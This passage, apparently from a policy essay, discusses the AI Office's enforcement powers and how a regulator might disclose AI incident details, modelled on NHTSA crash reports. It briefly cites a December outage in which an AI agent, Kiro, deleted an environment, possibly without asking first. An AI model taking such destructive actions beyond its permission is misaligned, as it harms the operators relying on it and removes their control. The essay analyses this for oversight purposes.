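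The Act's 2026 amendments give the AI Office some of that capacity for products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to keep documents, give access to its systems and explain them, and can fine it for misleading answers. It must also publish the main content of its enforcement decisions and name the parties. However, its task is to decide whether a company broke the Act. An AI agent can cause an outage without its maker breaking any law, and such a case might close without a public finding on the cause.

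A regulator can publish some details of an incident and withhold others. NHTSA releases the date, place and severity of a crash even when it withholds the description. An AI regulator could publish the date and length of an incident, the system involved, the harm and whether the company disputes the cause, while keeping logs and staff names confidential. It should withhold less than NHTSA does about what the system did, because the parties usually disagree about that. For the December outage, a regulator with the logs could have published whether Kiro asked before it deleted the environment, without revealing anything useful to attackers or competitors.
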